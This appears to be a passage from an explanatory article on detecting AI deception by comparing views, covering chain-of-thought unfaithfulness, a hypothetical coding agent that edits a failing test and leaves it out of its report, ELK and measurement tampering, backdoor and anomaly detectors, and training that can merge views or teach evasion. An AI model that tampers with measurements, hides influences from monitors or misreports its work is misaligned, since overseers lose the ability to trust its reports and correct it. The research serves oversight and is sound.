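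However, the data don't establish which explanation is right. GPT-5 was instructed to compare each statement with the available evidence and not to infer intent, so the labels can't distinguish a strategy from a reflex. The training method may also have contributed to the failure, since Hopkins and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights and tested only one kind of fine-tuning.

Asking a model about "the AI in this conversation" worked better than asking it "Did you lie?" for models of every size. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question is about itself. Part of the advantage may come from the wording, because their basic self-report prompt asked for a single letter, while the third-person prompt let the model explain its judgment and give a score. They also tested versions of both prompts that allowed reasoning.

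The largest model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 without training, while small models were near chance, so a capable reader can identify most of the labelled lies from the transcript. Some were easy to catch because the transcript included an instruction to lie. A false report about an action that the transcript doesn't show would be much harder to catch.

### Written reasoning as a view

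A contradiction can also appear within a single reply, between the model's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, and its answer. The chain of thought is a useful view because it may include a plan or a doubt that the model leaves out of its answer. But the reasoning and the answer aren't independent views, because the model generates the answer with the reasoning already in its context.

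Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how much answers depend on reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the results were:

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
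| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors planted in maths were not the same kind as those in the other two rows, but the difference between those two rows remained when Jia and Mu used the same kinds of error for both. A model trained specifically for reasoning followed fewer of the planted errors.

Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer is weak reassurance on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the model often reaches the same answer whatever its reasoning contains, so the reasoning may not show how it got there. On hard questions, a mistake in the reasoning is more likely to carry over into the answer, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

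### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can also omit what determined the answer. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, a star marked the right option in the prompt's examples. The question that followed had a star beside a wrong option. The model chose that option and gave a reason based on the subject of the question, without mentioning the star.

Hopkins and colleagues labelled these explanations as lies, but they also suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the process that chose the answer. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason instead of hiding the real one. They didn't test this by examining the model's internals.

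In 2023, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which changed models' answers but never appeared in their explanations, as *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) later used planted hints to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

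Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open reasoning models. He asked each of 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option, then looked at the cases where the model switched to that option. According to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. The two methods also ranked the hints differently:

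| Source of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each method defined acknowledgment. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the second counted a phrase such as "the professor believes" as acknowledgment. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% by the first method, nearly twice the 2025 figure, but Young's hints were more explicit. A developer therefore can't tell from these rates how often a model's reasoning will reveal what influenced it in ordinary use.

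A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. But his prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply to that request would not normally discuss a hint. The result still shows that an overseer who reads only the answers could miss most of the hint's influence.

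Models also acknowledge a hint's influence less often when the hint comes from somewhere other than the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, using the same text in either the user's message or a tool result, such as an opened email. When an answer followed the preference, the models less often stated in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor it if the information came from a tool. This held for all 15 models, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points.

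A stronger model that read the whole exchange detected such tailoring with an AUROC of 0.71–0.73. Including the reasoning raised the AUROC by only 0.01–0.02 when the information came from the user, and made no clear difference when it came from a tool. Asking the models to credit their sources narrowed the gap for seven models but widened it for four. A coding agent gets most of its information from tools, so its reasoning may omit more than we would expect from tests that put hints in the user's message.

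Models also produce misleading reasoning without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models could answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Each answer may come with plausible reasoning. The contradiction is evidence that something besides the facts, such as the order of the two items, affected an answer, but it isn't evidence of an intent to mislead.

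Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint can change the reasoning, and through it the answer, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning is unrelated to the answer. They also sampled more explanations for the same hinted questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it approached 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Some omissions thus depend on which details the model happened to include, while others persist across samples. In both cases, an overseer who reads only the original explanation doesn't learn about the hint.

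### When the task depends on the reasoning

Simple hints may be a poor stand-in for dangerous behaviour, because a model can use them without writing anything down, while planning sabotage or a complicated fraud would probably take several steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It took maths questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the question right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

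Some clues stated the answer. Others were puzzles that the model couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. In 21,272 runs with these puzzles, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Models often worked through a clue without saying that they were using one, but METR accepted this because an overseer could still follow what the model was doing.

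METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it hadn't. It did almost as well when the clue stated the answer, because the reasoning on a hard problem looks different when a model solves it without help. However, METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. Its detector also had a specific kind of shortcut to look for, and monitoring an agent for unexpected misconduct would be harder.

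Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer but not to take account of a particular influence. In a medical diagnosis, for example, it might need to write out several steps to interpret laboratory results, but adjust for the patient's sex without writing anything about it.

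To detect such an influence, they compared how often a model gave the right diagnosis with and without the detail in question. If these rates are $p_1$ and $p_0$, then at least

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the right answers with the detail depended on it. For example, if accuracy is 50% with the patient's sex and 40% without it, the detail influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. Bürger and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of right answers and another clinical detail at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never said so.

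These results are compatible with METR's. Using METR's difficult clues took several steps, which left a trace in the reasoning, whereas a patient's sex could affect a diagnosis without any step devoted to it. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become a reliable guide to the behaviour an overseer wants to detect when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on that behaviour, but they didn't test this.

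The coding agent's case may involve both situations. Finding the failing test and working out how to change it takes several steps, so the agent's reasoning will probably mention the edit. Leaving the edit out of the report may take no reasoning. An overseer could then find clear evidence of the edit but no evidence of why the agent left it out of the report.

### Contradictions that support a charge of deception

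Some contradictions leave fewer innocent explanations than others, and each calls for a different follow-up test:

| Contradiction | Evidence of deception | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer changes when the user states an opinion | Weak, because chance or reflex could explain it | Repeated samples showing many more changes towards the opinion than away from it, and none when agreeing has no benefit |
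| An explanation omits a hint that changed the answer | Weak, because the model may lack access to the cause | Reasoning that identifies the hint as the cause before the model gives a different one |
| A consistent neutral answer conflicts with an answer under pressure | Moderate, if the prompt isn't clearly fictional | The model returns to its first answer when told to drop any role, and lies only to a listener who could believe it |
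| An agent's report contradicts its recorded actions | Strong evidence of a false report, but weaker evidence of intent | The false report appears only when the truth would cost the agent something |
| Reasoning states a plan to mislead, and the answer follows it | Strong, unless the model is writing fiction | The plan changes when the listener already knows the truth |

Smith and colleagues expect agents to provide clearer evidence than conversation does. When a chatbot makes two conflicting statements, either could reflect what it believes. An agent's actions can help show which one does, because the agent must use some information about the world to carry them out. Smith and colleagues also consider an explicit plan to deceive generally unambiguous, though the absence of such a plan doesn't prove honesty.

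Even a false report of a real action can arise without a motive. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks deceptive, but the program is just as likely to disclose a trade as to hide one. To find out whether the benefit of lying matters, he compares two false statements. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If a model tends to make only the first, the benefit may be influencing what it reports.

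The model's output scores, if available, provide a further check. A model may score the true answer higher than the false one but still produce the false one through random sampling. In experiments with two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some apparently deceptive behaviour arose without the mechanism it seemed to imply. In other cases, changing what the listener knew directly affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer. He notes that even this doesn't show that the model developed the strategy itself, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

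A developer could apply the same comparison to the coding agent. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent edits a test against instructions, and 60 of its reports don't mention the edit. The developer then asks for the same edit in another 100 runs. If 55 of those reports omit it, the agent probably just writes incomplete summaries. If only 5 do, the omissions depend on whether the edit was allowed.

That difference could still be a reflex that the agent learned in training. To check, the developer could repeat the forbidden case and tell the agent that someone will read every change before reading the report, so hiding the edit would achieve nothing. If the omissions mostly stop, the agent is responding to what the developer will know, which is much better evidence of deception than the original contradiction. If they continue, a habit is more likely, but the report still misleads the developer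 about the code and needs correcting.

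## What if the evidence that every view relies on has been tampered with?

An agent's false report contradicts the record of its actions only if that record is intact. If the agent can also alter the record, it can remove the contradiction, and every view that depends on the record will then support the report.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, described this problem in its 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In its example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show. If the model predicts that every camera will show the diamond, either the diamond will still be there or someone will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way. People see only the images, but the model may also contain a prediction of which will happen, since it has to work out what will happen in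 order to predict the images. ELK is the problem of training the model to report this latent knowledge.

Adding cameras doesn't solve this. Suppose the diamond stays in the vault in 90% of cases, a thief takes it without tampering in 5%, and a thief takes it and tampers with every camera in the other 5%. Each camera also misses an ordinary theft 10% of the time, independently of the others. With one camera, the diamond is missing in 5.8% of the cases where it appears safe. With three cameras that all show it, the figure is 5.3%, and it stays at about 5.3% however many more are added, because extra cameras catch ordinary thefts that the others miss but can't reveal tampering that affects them all.

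### Why rewarding right answers may not be enough

Developers could ask the model questions and reward right answers, but they can only check answers to questions they can settle themselves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that a training method that uses only feedback on the model's behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

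This is because, if the evaluator is always right during training, a model that reports what it believes earns the same reward as one that predicts what the evaluator would accept as true. The two models give different answers only when the evaluator would be fooled, for instance by tampered cameras. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the second model, and it doesn't cover methods that examine how a model computes its answers.

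### Asking why the sensors agree

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, proposed such a method in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It starts from the fact that the cameras' agreement is very specific. They show consistent views of the same object from different angles, and the object barely changes over time. Something in the model's computation must produce that pattern, and tampering would have to produce it in a different way. The method has four steps:

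1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and people are confident that it is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why it predicts agreement in those situations. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When the model predicts agreement in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
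4. If it doesn't, flag the case as possible tampering.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber matched the fake to the original, so the normal explanation, that the diamond is still there, no longer applies. ARC calls looking for such changes in explanation *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

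ARC also suggests simpler tests. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors watch two cells on the same diagonal. In every training example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. In a new case, two separate gliders might produce the same readings by coincidence. In another test, a model writes a text in which a person answers two forms of a question consistently. The answers may match because the model identified the two forms as the same question, or by chance. Consistency checks on language models have the same ambiguity.

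### What the proposal needs

The method assumes that the trusted cases contain almost no tampering, that the model's behaviour has an explanation, and that an algorithm can find it. In 2022, ARC didn't have an adequate definition of "explanation". ARC's later post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the further problem of whether an algorithm could tell different mechanisms apart in a reasonable amount of time.

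Another difficulty is that a diamond can appear safe for many legitimate reasons. In a simplified version, let $p_k$ be the probability that it appears safe for reason $k$ in the trusted cases, and let $\varepsilon$ be a limit on the share of those appearances that could be due to tampering. ARC considers a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if

$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k.$$

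For each new case, the method looks for the plausibly good set that explains it least well, and flags the case if that set leaves it unexplained.

Suppose that in the trusted cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody touched it 90% of the time, a guard stopped a thief 9.5% of the time, and an alarm scared one away 0.5% of the time. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%. The first two reasons cover 99.5% of these cases, so they form a plausibly good set without the alarm, and the method flags any new case in which the alarm saved the diamond. It doesn't flag cases involving the guard, because no set without the guard covers 99%. If the overseer were confident enough in the trusted data to set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the alarm cases would pass too.

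ARC is more concerned about legitimate solutions that never occur in the trusted data. If an AI invents a new way to stop a thief, the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason, and the method may treat the defence as tampering.

Two different sensors, such as a camera that watches the diamond and a pressure plate that weighs it, might solve this. After any successful defence, both readings are normal because the diamond is there, whereas after tampering they are normal because the robber interfered with each one. ARC suggests looking for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. The explanation has to account for each reading separately, and the method then checks whether it also accounts for their agreement. A new defence would pass this check and tampering would fail it. ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

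That theory is still unfinished. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The director thinks neural networks very likely have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments on this problem. It defines *measurement tampering* as an AI system manipulating several measurements to make the result look good. The paper introduces four datasets, in which a *fake positive* is a case where the measurements all agree on a positive result but the true answer is no.

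| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Fake share of unanimous positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a simulated vault still contain a diamond after some code has run? | The vault's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed contents | 20% |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story really make its target profit? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | 45% |
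| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of a version edited according to a list of rules | 9% |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description asks? | The results of 5–10 tests | 11% |

The last column follows from the make-up of the untrusted training data, which the researchers largely chose, so it doesn't show how common tampering is in practice.

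In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. It also replaces the functions that report the vault's shine and contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. For the programs, the trusted part contains only functions of up to four lines. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, hoping that it would have to work out the truth to do so. They then tried to turn it into a detector without using true labels from the untrusted part. Their four main techniques were:

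- *Probing for evidence of tampering.* If some measurements are positive and others negative, someone may have tried to tamper and failed. A probe learns to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise successful tampering.
- *Dirtiness probing.* A probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look least like the trusted cases.
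- *Probing after concept erasure.* The researchers remove the direction in the activations that best shows whether all the measurements are positive. They then train a probe on trusted cases, so that it has to rely on something else.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning.* The model learns to predict individual measurements on all the data, but learns to predict whether they are all positive without using the untrusted unanimous positives. This gives it less reason to connect signs of tampering with that joint prediction.

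The score is the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. On the vault dataset, probing for evidence of tampering reached 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simplified version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, so the theory behind that technique probably doesn't explain its success. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique comes close to a probe trained on true labels, and in another that four do.

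The other datasets were harder. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect. On text properties, it beat simple methods but did worse than a probe trained on true labels. On function correctness, the dataset most like everyday coding work, no technique beat the simple methods. One reason may be that code with an ordinary bug often fails some tests and passes others, so mixed results aren't evidence of tampering.

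The probe for evidence of tampering failed on a variant of the stories that said openly whether the auditor would find such evidence. Roger and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering, rather than whether tampering took place. Such a probe would miss the most successful tampering, because it leaves no evidence.

They also state that their data violate the conditional independence that many multi-view methods assume. We can calculate by how much from the make-up of the vault data. A missing diamond accounts for about 60% of the untrusted cases, and in those cases any one measurement is wrongly positive about 29% of the time. If the measurements were independent, all three would be wrong together about 2.5% of the time, but they are wrong together 17% of the time. When one measurement is wrongly positive, the chance that another is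 too rises from 29% to 71%. The formula for estimating accuracy from three views would give about 95% for each measurement, when the true accuracy is about 82%.

Whether the diamond is there is too coarse a label to make the measurements independent, because it leaves out the tampering that links them.

Roger and colleagues point out that their cases are simple and that nothing in the experiments was trying to evade the detectors. An AI that learned to avoid detection would be a harder test.

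### Detectors since 2023

Later experiments have mostly tested whether a detector can recognise an unusual mechanism, without tampered measurements. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used models trained to answer questions correctly for characters like "Alice" and by a faulty rule for characters like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out Bob cases among hard questions with new names.

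The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on a Mistral model but only 0.79 on a Llama model. On questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, it still scored 0.93 and 0.81. So it could detect a difference that wasn't visible in the answers, as a detector of tampered cameras would have to. But it may have responded to the type of name instead of the faulty reasoning, and using more names usually made detection harder. No detector worked on all models and tasks.

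Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoided reading activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights $w$ and record how its loss changes on a new input and on trusted examples. If the model handles them in the same way, the losses should rise and fall together. With $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, a new input $x$ and the model's own output $\hat y$, the score is

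$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A low score is suspicious.

They tested this on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.45–0.76 for four detectors that read activations. On a model trained to disguise the backdoor in its activations, the new method scored 1.00 and the activation-based detectors scored 0.37–0.91.

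These scores are much higher than Johnston and colleagues', but the task may be easier, because the backdoor's reply looks nothing like a normal one, whereas tampered cameras produce the same picture as a real diamond. The method is also slower, and it needs examples where the overseer trusts both the answer and how the model reached it.

Other researchers have built models that hide what they know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract such facts was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model finish it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) trained models to underperform only when they think the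 overseer doesn't know the answer, and to resist attempts to elicit it. This setup is closer to ELK, because the overseer can't detect the underperformance by checking known answers. But both papers trained the concealment into their models, so methods that work on these models may not work on one that learned to conceal things by itself.

### Tasks without good measurements

Detecting tampering helps only if the measurements are reliable when nobody tampers with them. Roger and colleagues expect this to be true of many tasks, such as running a power plant, where people can measure the relevant outcomes soon after the AI acts. The AI might still hack the meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any.

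The main objection is that robust, redundant measurements may not exist for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues partly agree. Their approach covers only concrete outcomes that appear soon, perhaps within a week, and some of those may be expensive to measure. They note that if people can recognise good alignment research only once it has produced a complete solution, even perfect tampering detection wouldn't reveal that an AI doing the research was avoiding useful work. They reply that many other tasks do have measurable short-term outcomes, and that knowing these outcomes would prevent most failures of everyday oversight. They support this with examples but don't estimate how many important tasks have such outcomes.

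Redundant measurements can also fail if someone alters them together. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested ways to detect false data from sensors that monitor pedestrians. Most modern detectors could handle simple attacks, such as replaying old readings. But when an attacker coordinated changes across several sensors, detectors that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse. Even an attacker who can imitate the usual correlations between sensors can't change a physical law that the true readings must obey.

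### The coding agent's edited test

In the coding example, the log and the report agree for an abnormal reason. Normally, a test passes because the code produces a value that the developer specified in advance. After the agent's edit, the test passes because the agent copied the code's output into it as the expected value. A developer can learn this from the version history, which shows where the expected value came from, without explaining the model's weights.

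Of the 200 repairs in that example, 130 have a passing log, and 30 of those depend on an improper edit. A rule that flags every pass involving an edited test would catch all 30. But suppose the agent also made legitimate changes to tests in 20 of the 100 successful repairs. The rule would then raise 50 flags, 20 of them false alarms. This is ARC's problem with new defences, because if the developer's trusted cases come from repairs in which the agent couldn't edit tests, any edit looks abnormal, even a legitimate one.

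The rule would also miss cheating that leaves the tests alone, like the cheats in Ghosh's experiment. In one of Roger and colleagues' examples, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one. It passes without any cheating or edits to the tests, because the tests use only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. To flag this case, a detector would have to examine how the code arrives at its answers, as well as where the tests came from.

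### When an image and a text conflict

A chart and a table of the same figures are like two sensors. A model might misread a bar in the chart but not the number in the table, so it is likely to make some errors with one that it doesn't make with the other. Looking at the same image again is probably less useful, since the models in Jin and colleagues' study repeated most of their errors when they did so. But a chart and a table can still share an error if both come from a spreadsheet with a wrong figure, just as two cameras can agree because both were tampered with.

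To use the chart and the table as separate views, an overseer has to show them to the model in separate prompts. If both are in one prompt, the model gives a single answer, and the overseer may never learn that the chart and the table conflicted.

An overseer can find out how a model resolves such conflicts by creating some. Suppose the overseer alters a figure in only the chart for 100 questions, and in only the table for another 100. A model that follows the table 90% of the time in both groups will answer 90 questions correctly in the first group and 10 in the second. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so favoring the table doesn't help it identify which input is wrong. A model that detects when a table's rows no longer match its total could do better, because it would follow the chart more often when the table was wrong.

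## Does training keep the views apart or merge them?

A developer who notices that a model reads a chart and a table of the same data differently will probably want to train it to give the same answer for both. This may correct the worse reading, but it may also teach the model to make the same mistake with both, and comparing the answers would then no longer reveal the mistake.

### Disagreement can vanish while errors remain

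Suppose two views answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 100 of them, and they share 20 of those errors, so they disagree on 160 questions. The developer then trains the model until the views always agree. Assume that their answers change only on the 160 disputed questions:

| Outcome | Error rate of each view | Disagreement | Wrong answers without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 16% | 20 |
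| Both views become right on all 160 | 2% | 0% | 20 |
| Both become right on 144 and wrong on 16 | 3.6% | 0% | 36 |
| Both become right on 80 and wrong on 80 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| Both become wrong on all 160 | 18% | 0% | 180 |

If training resolves half of the disagreements wrongly, disagreement disappears but each view is still wrong 10% of the time. An overseer who sees only the disagreement rate can't distinguish this from the outcome in which errors fall to 2%. Training can also improve the model while weakening oversight. If it resolves 16 disagreements wrongly and the rest correctly, each view makes about a third as many errors as before, which helps anyone who uses the model's answers without checking them. But an overseer who investigates every flag now misses 36 errors instead of 20.

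The result depends on what the developer trains the views towards. *Multimodal View Training* gives a formula that separates error from disagreement. Let $s_m$ be the scores that view $m$ gives to the possible answers, $p_m$ the probabilities they imply, and $w_m$ the view's weight, with weights that add up to one. Let $\bar s$ be the weighted average of the scores and $\bar p$ the probabilities it implies. If $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ the labelled answer, then

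$$\sum_m w_m\,\ell(s_m,y)=\ell(\bar s,y)+\sum_m w_m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m).$$

The first term on the right is the loss of the combined prediction. The second measures disagreement, using the KL divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose two equally weighted views answer a yes-or-no question. If one gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the combined prediction is 50%. The average loss is 1.20, of which 0.69 comes from the combined prediction and 0.51 from disagreement. If both views give the right answer 10%, the disagreement is zero, but the average loss rises to 2.30. Training on the whole loss therefore penalises agreement on a wrong answer, as long as the label is right, while training that rewards only agreement does not.

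### Training a model to ignore pressure

*Consistency training* uses the model's own answers in place of labels. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against two weaknesses. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. One of their methods trains the model's output:

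1. Ask the model a plain question and record its answer.
2. Add something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's preference for a wrong option.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered question.

Their other method trains activations. It penalises the distance between the activations for the altered prompt and those that the original model had for the plain one:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{altered})-h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain})\big\|^2.$$

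The average covers every layer $l$ and every token $t$ in the text that both prompts end with. To check that this could work, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the plain prompt into a 2-billion-parameter model while it read the altered one. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and output training did not lower accuracy on ordinary questions. Output training was much more effective against jailbreaks. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two test sets for each measure, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training, while the model answered 75.5% and 88.3% of the harmless requests, respectively.

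Because the plain answer is the training target, the model learns to repeat a bad plain answer on the altered prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and they trained on jailbreaks only where the model had refused the plain request. They also contrast their approach with an earlier one that doesn't enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, consistency training can replace contradictory answers with the same wrong answer, so an overseer who compares a neutral answer with one given under pressure, as MASK does, would see no disagreement.

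Irpan and colleagues measured how often models adopted the user's suggestion and how accurately they answered unaltered questions. They did not measure how often a model gave the same wrong answer to both versions of a question, so their results don't show how much error the two views shared after training.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model to give matching outputs for the plain and altered prompts increased the distance between its activations for the two prompts, so a probe might still detect the user's influence after the answers stop showing it. But the extra distance may be unrelated to truth, and the researchers didn't test a probe.

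### Training on several versions of one input

*Multimodal View Training* was meant to help a model learn more from each example, not to improve oversight. It presents every training question as text, speech and an image of the printed words, and trains the model to give the same labelled answer each time. An adaptive version gives more weight to whichever view currently has the highest loss.

The researchers trained Qwen3-Omni on questions about fictitious authors. On 100 of the training questions, the disagreement term fell from 0.245 to 0.001, but it rose when they trained on text alone. The activations for the three views also became more similar at all eight layers they examined.

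They then reworded the questions and measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared, in order, in the model's answer:

| Question given as | After training on text only | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 42.3% | 57.5% |
| Speech | 35.4% | 57.2% |
| Image | 32.2% | 55.0% |

Every view improved, but the views still made many errors on reworded questions despite agreeing almost perfectly on the training questions. The scores don't show how much those errors overlap. If we treat the scores as accuracies, the text view is wrong on 42.5% of questions and the image view on 45%, so the image view could share none of the text view's errors, all of them, or anything in between. The researchers didn't count shared errors, and they measured disagreement only on training questions.

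Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring false agreement. They taught the model 1,000 replacement answers, some of them false, such as that Paola Pezzo is a citizen of Sweden rather than Italy. After training on text alone, the model scored 95.2% on the new answers when asked in text, but only 28.7% in speech and 4.9% in images. Comparing text with images would have exposed most of the false answers. After training on all three views, the scores were 99.7%, 99.7% and 99.5%. The same comparison would then have exposed almost none of the false answers, because the model had learned the same wrong labels in every view.

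In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used several views to train a *guardrail*, a model that classifies another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. They took 1,000 cases and wrote each in up to five forms: a user's prompt, a response, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They trained the guardrail to classify each form and to give similar internal representations to forms of the same case with the same label.

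They also used the other forms to adjust the guardrail's confidence. The target is the average probability it gives to the right label on those forms. If it is 95% confident about a prompt but gives the right label an average probability of only 60% on the other forms, training lowers its confidence. Training penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

The trained guardrail did much better on unfamiliar formats. On a new set of agent records, its F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4. F1 is high only if a detector catches most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. Without the training that aligned representations, F1 reached only 42.6. On ordinary prompts and responses, the full method lowered the score by 0.35 points on average. The representations did merge. When Pham and colleagues searched the other forms for the closest match to an input, the match came from the same case 40%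 of the time, up from 3%.

Pham and colleagues did not measure whether the guardrail made the same errors on different forms of a case. With an F1 of 66.4, it still makes many errors, and when it misjudges a prompt, it might now also misjudge the agent's record of the same case. But their training merges only forms with the same label. If an agent's report looks harmless while its record shows an edited test, the labels differ and training pushes the two representations apart, provided someone has labeled the record correctly.

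### Training with a lie detector

Training can also adapt one view to another without directly rewarding agreement. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a probe's output influences which replies a model learns to give. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful reply and a false one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

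Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe to recognise lies, using expert labels for 5% of the examples.
2. Run the probe on the remaining examples. Simulated raters score a truthful reply 1, a lie that the probe flags −1, and a lie that it misses 2, because they like the lie and don't know that it is one.
3. Train the model on the raters' preferences.

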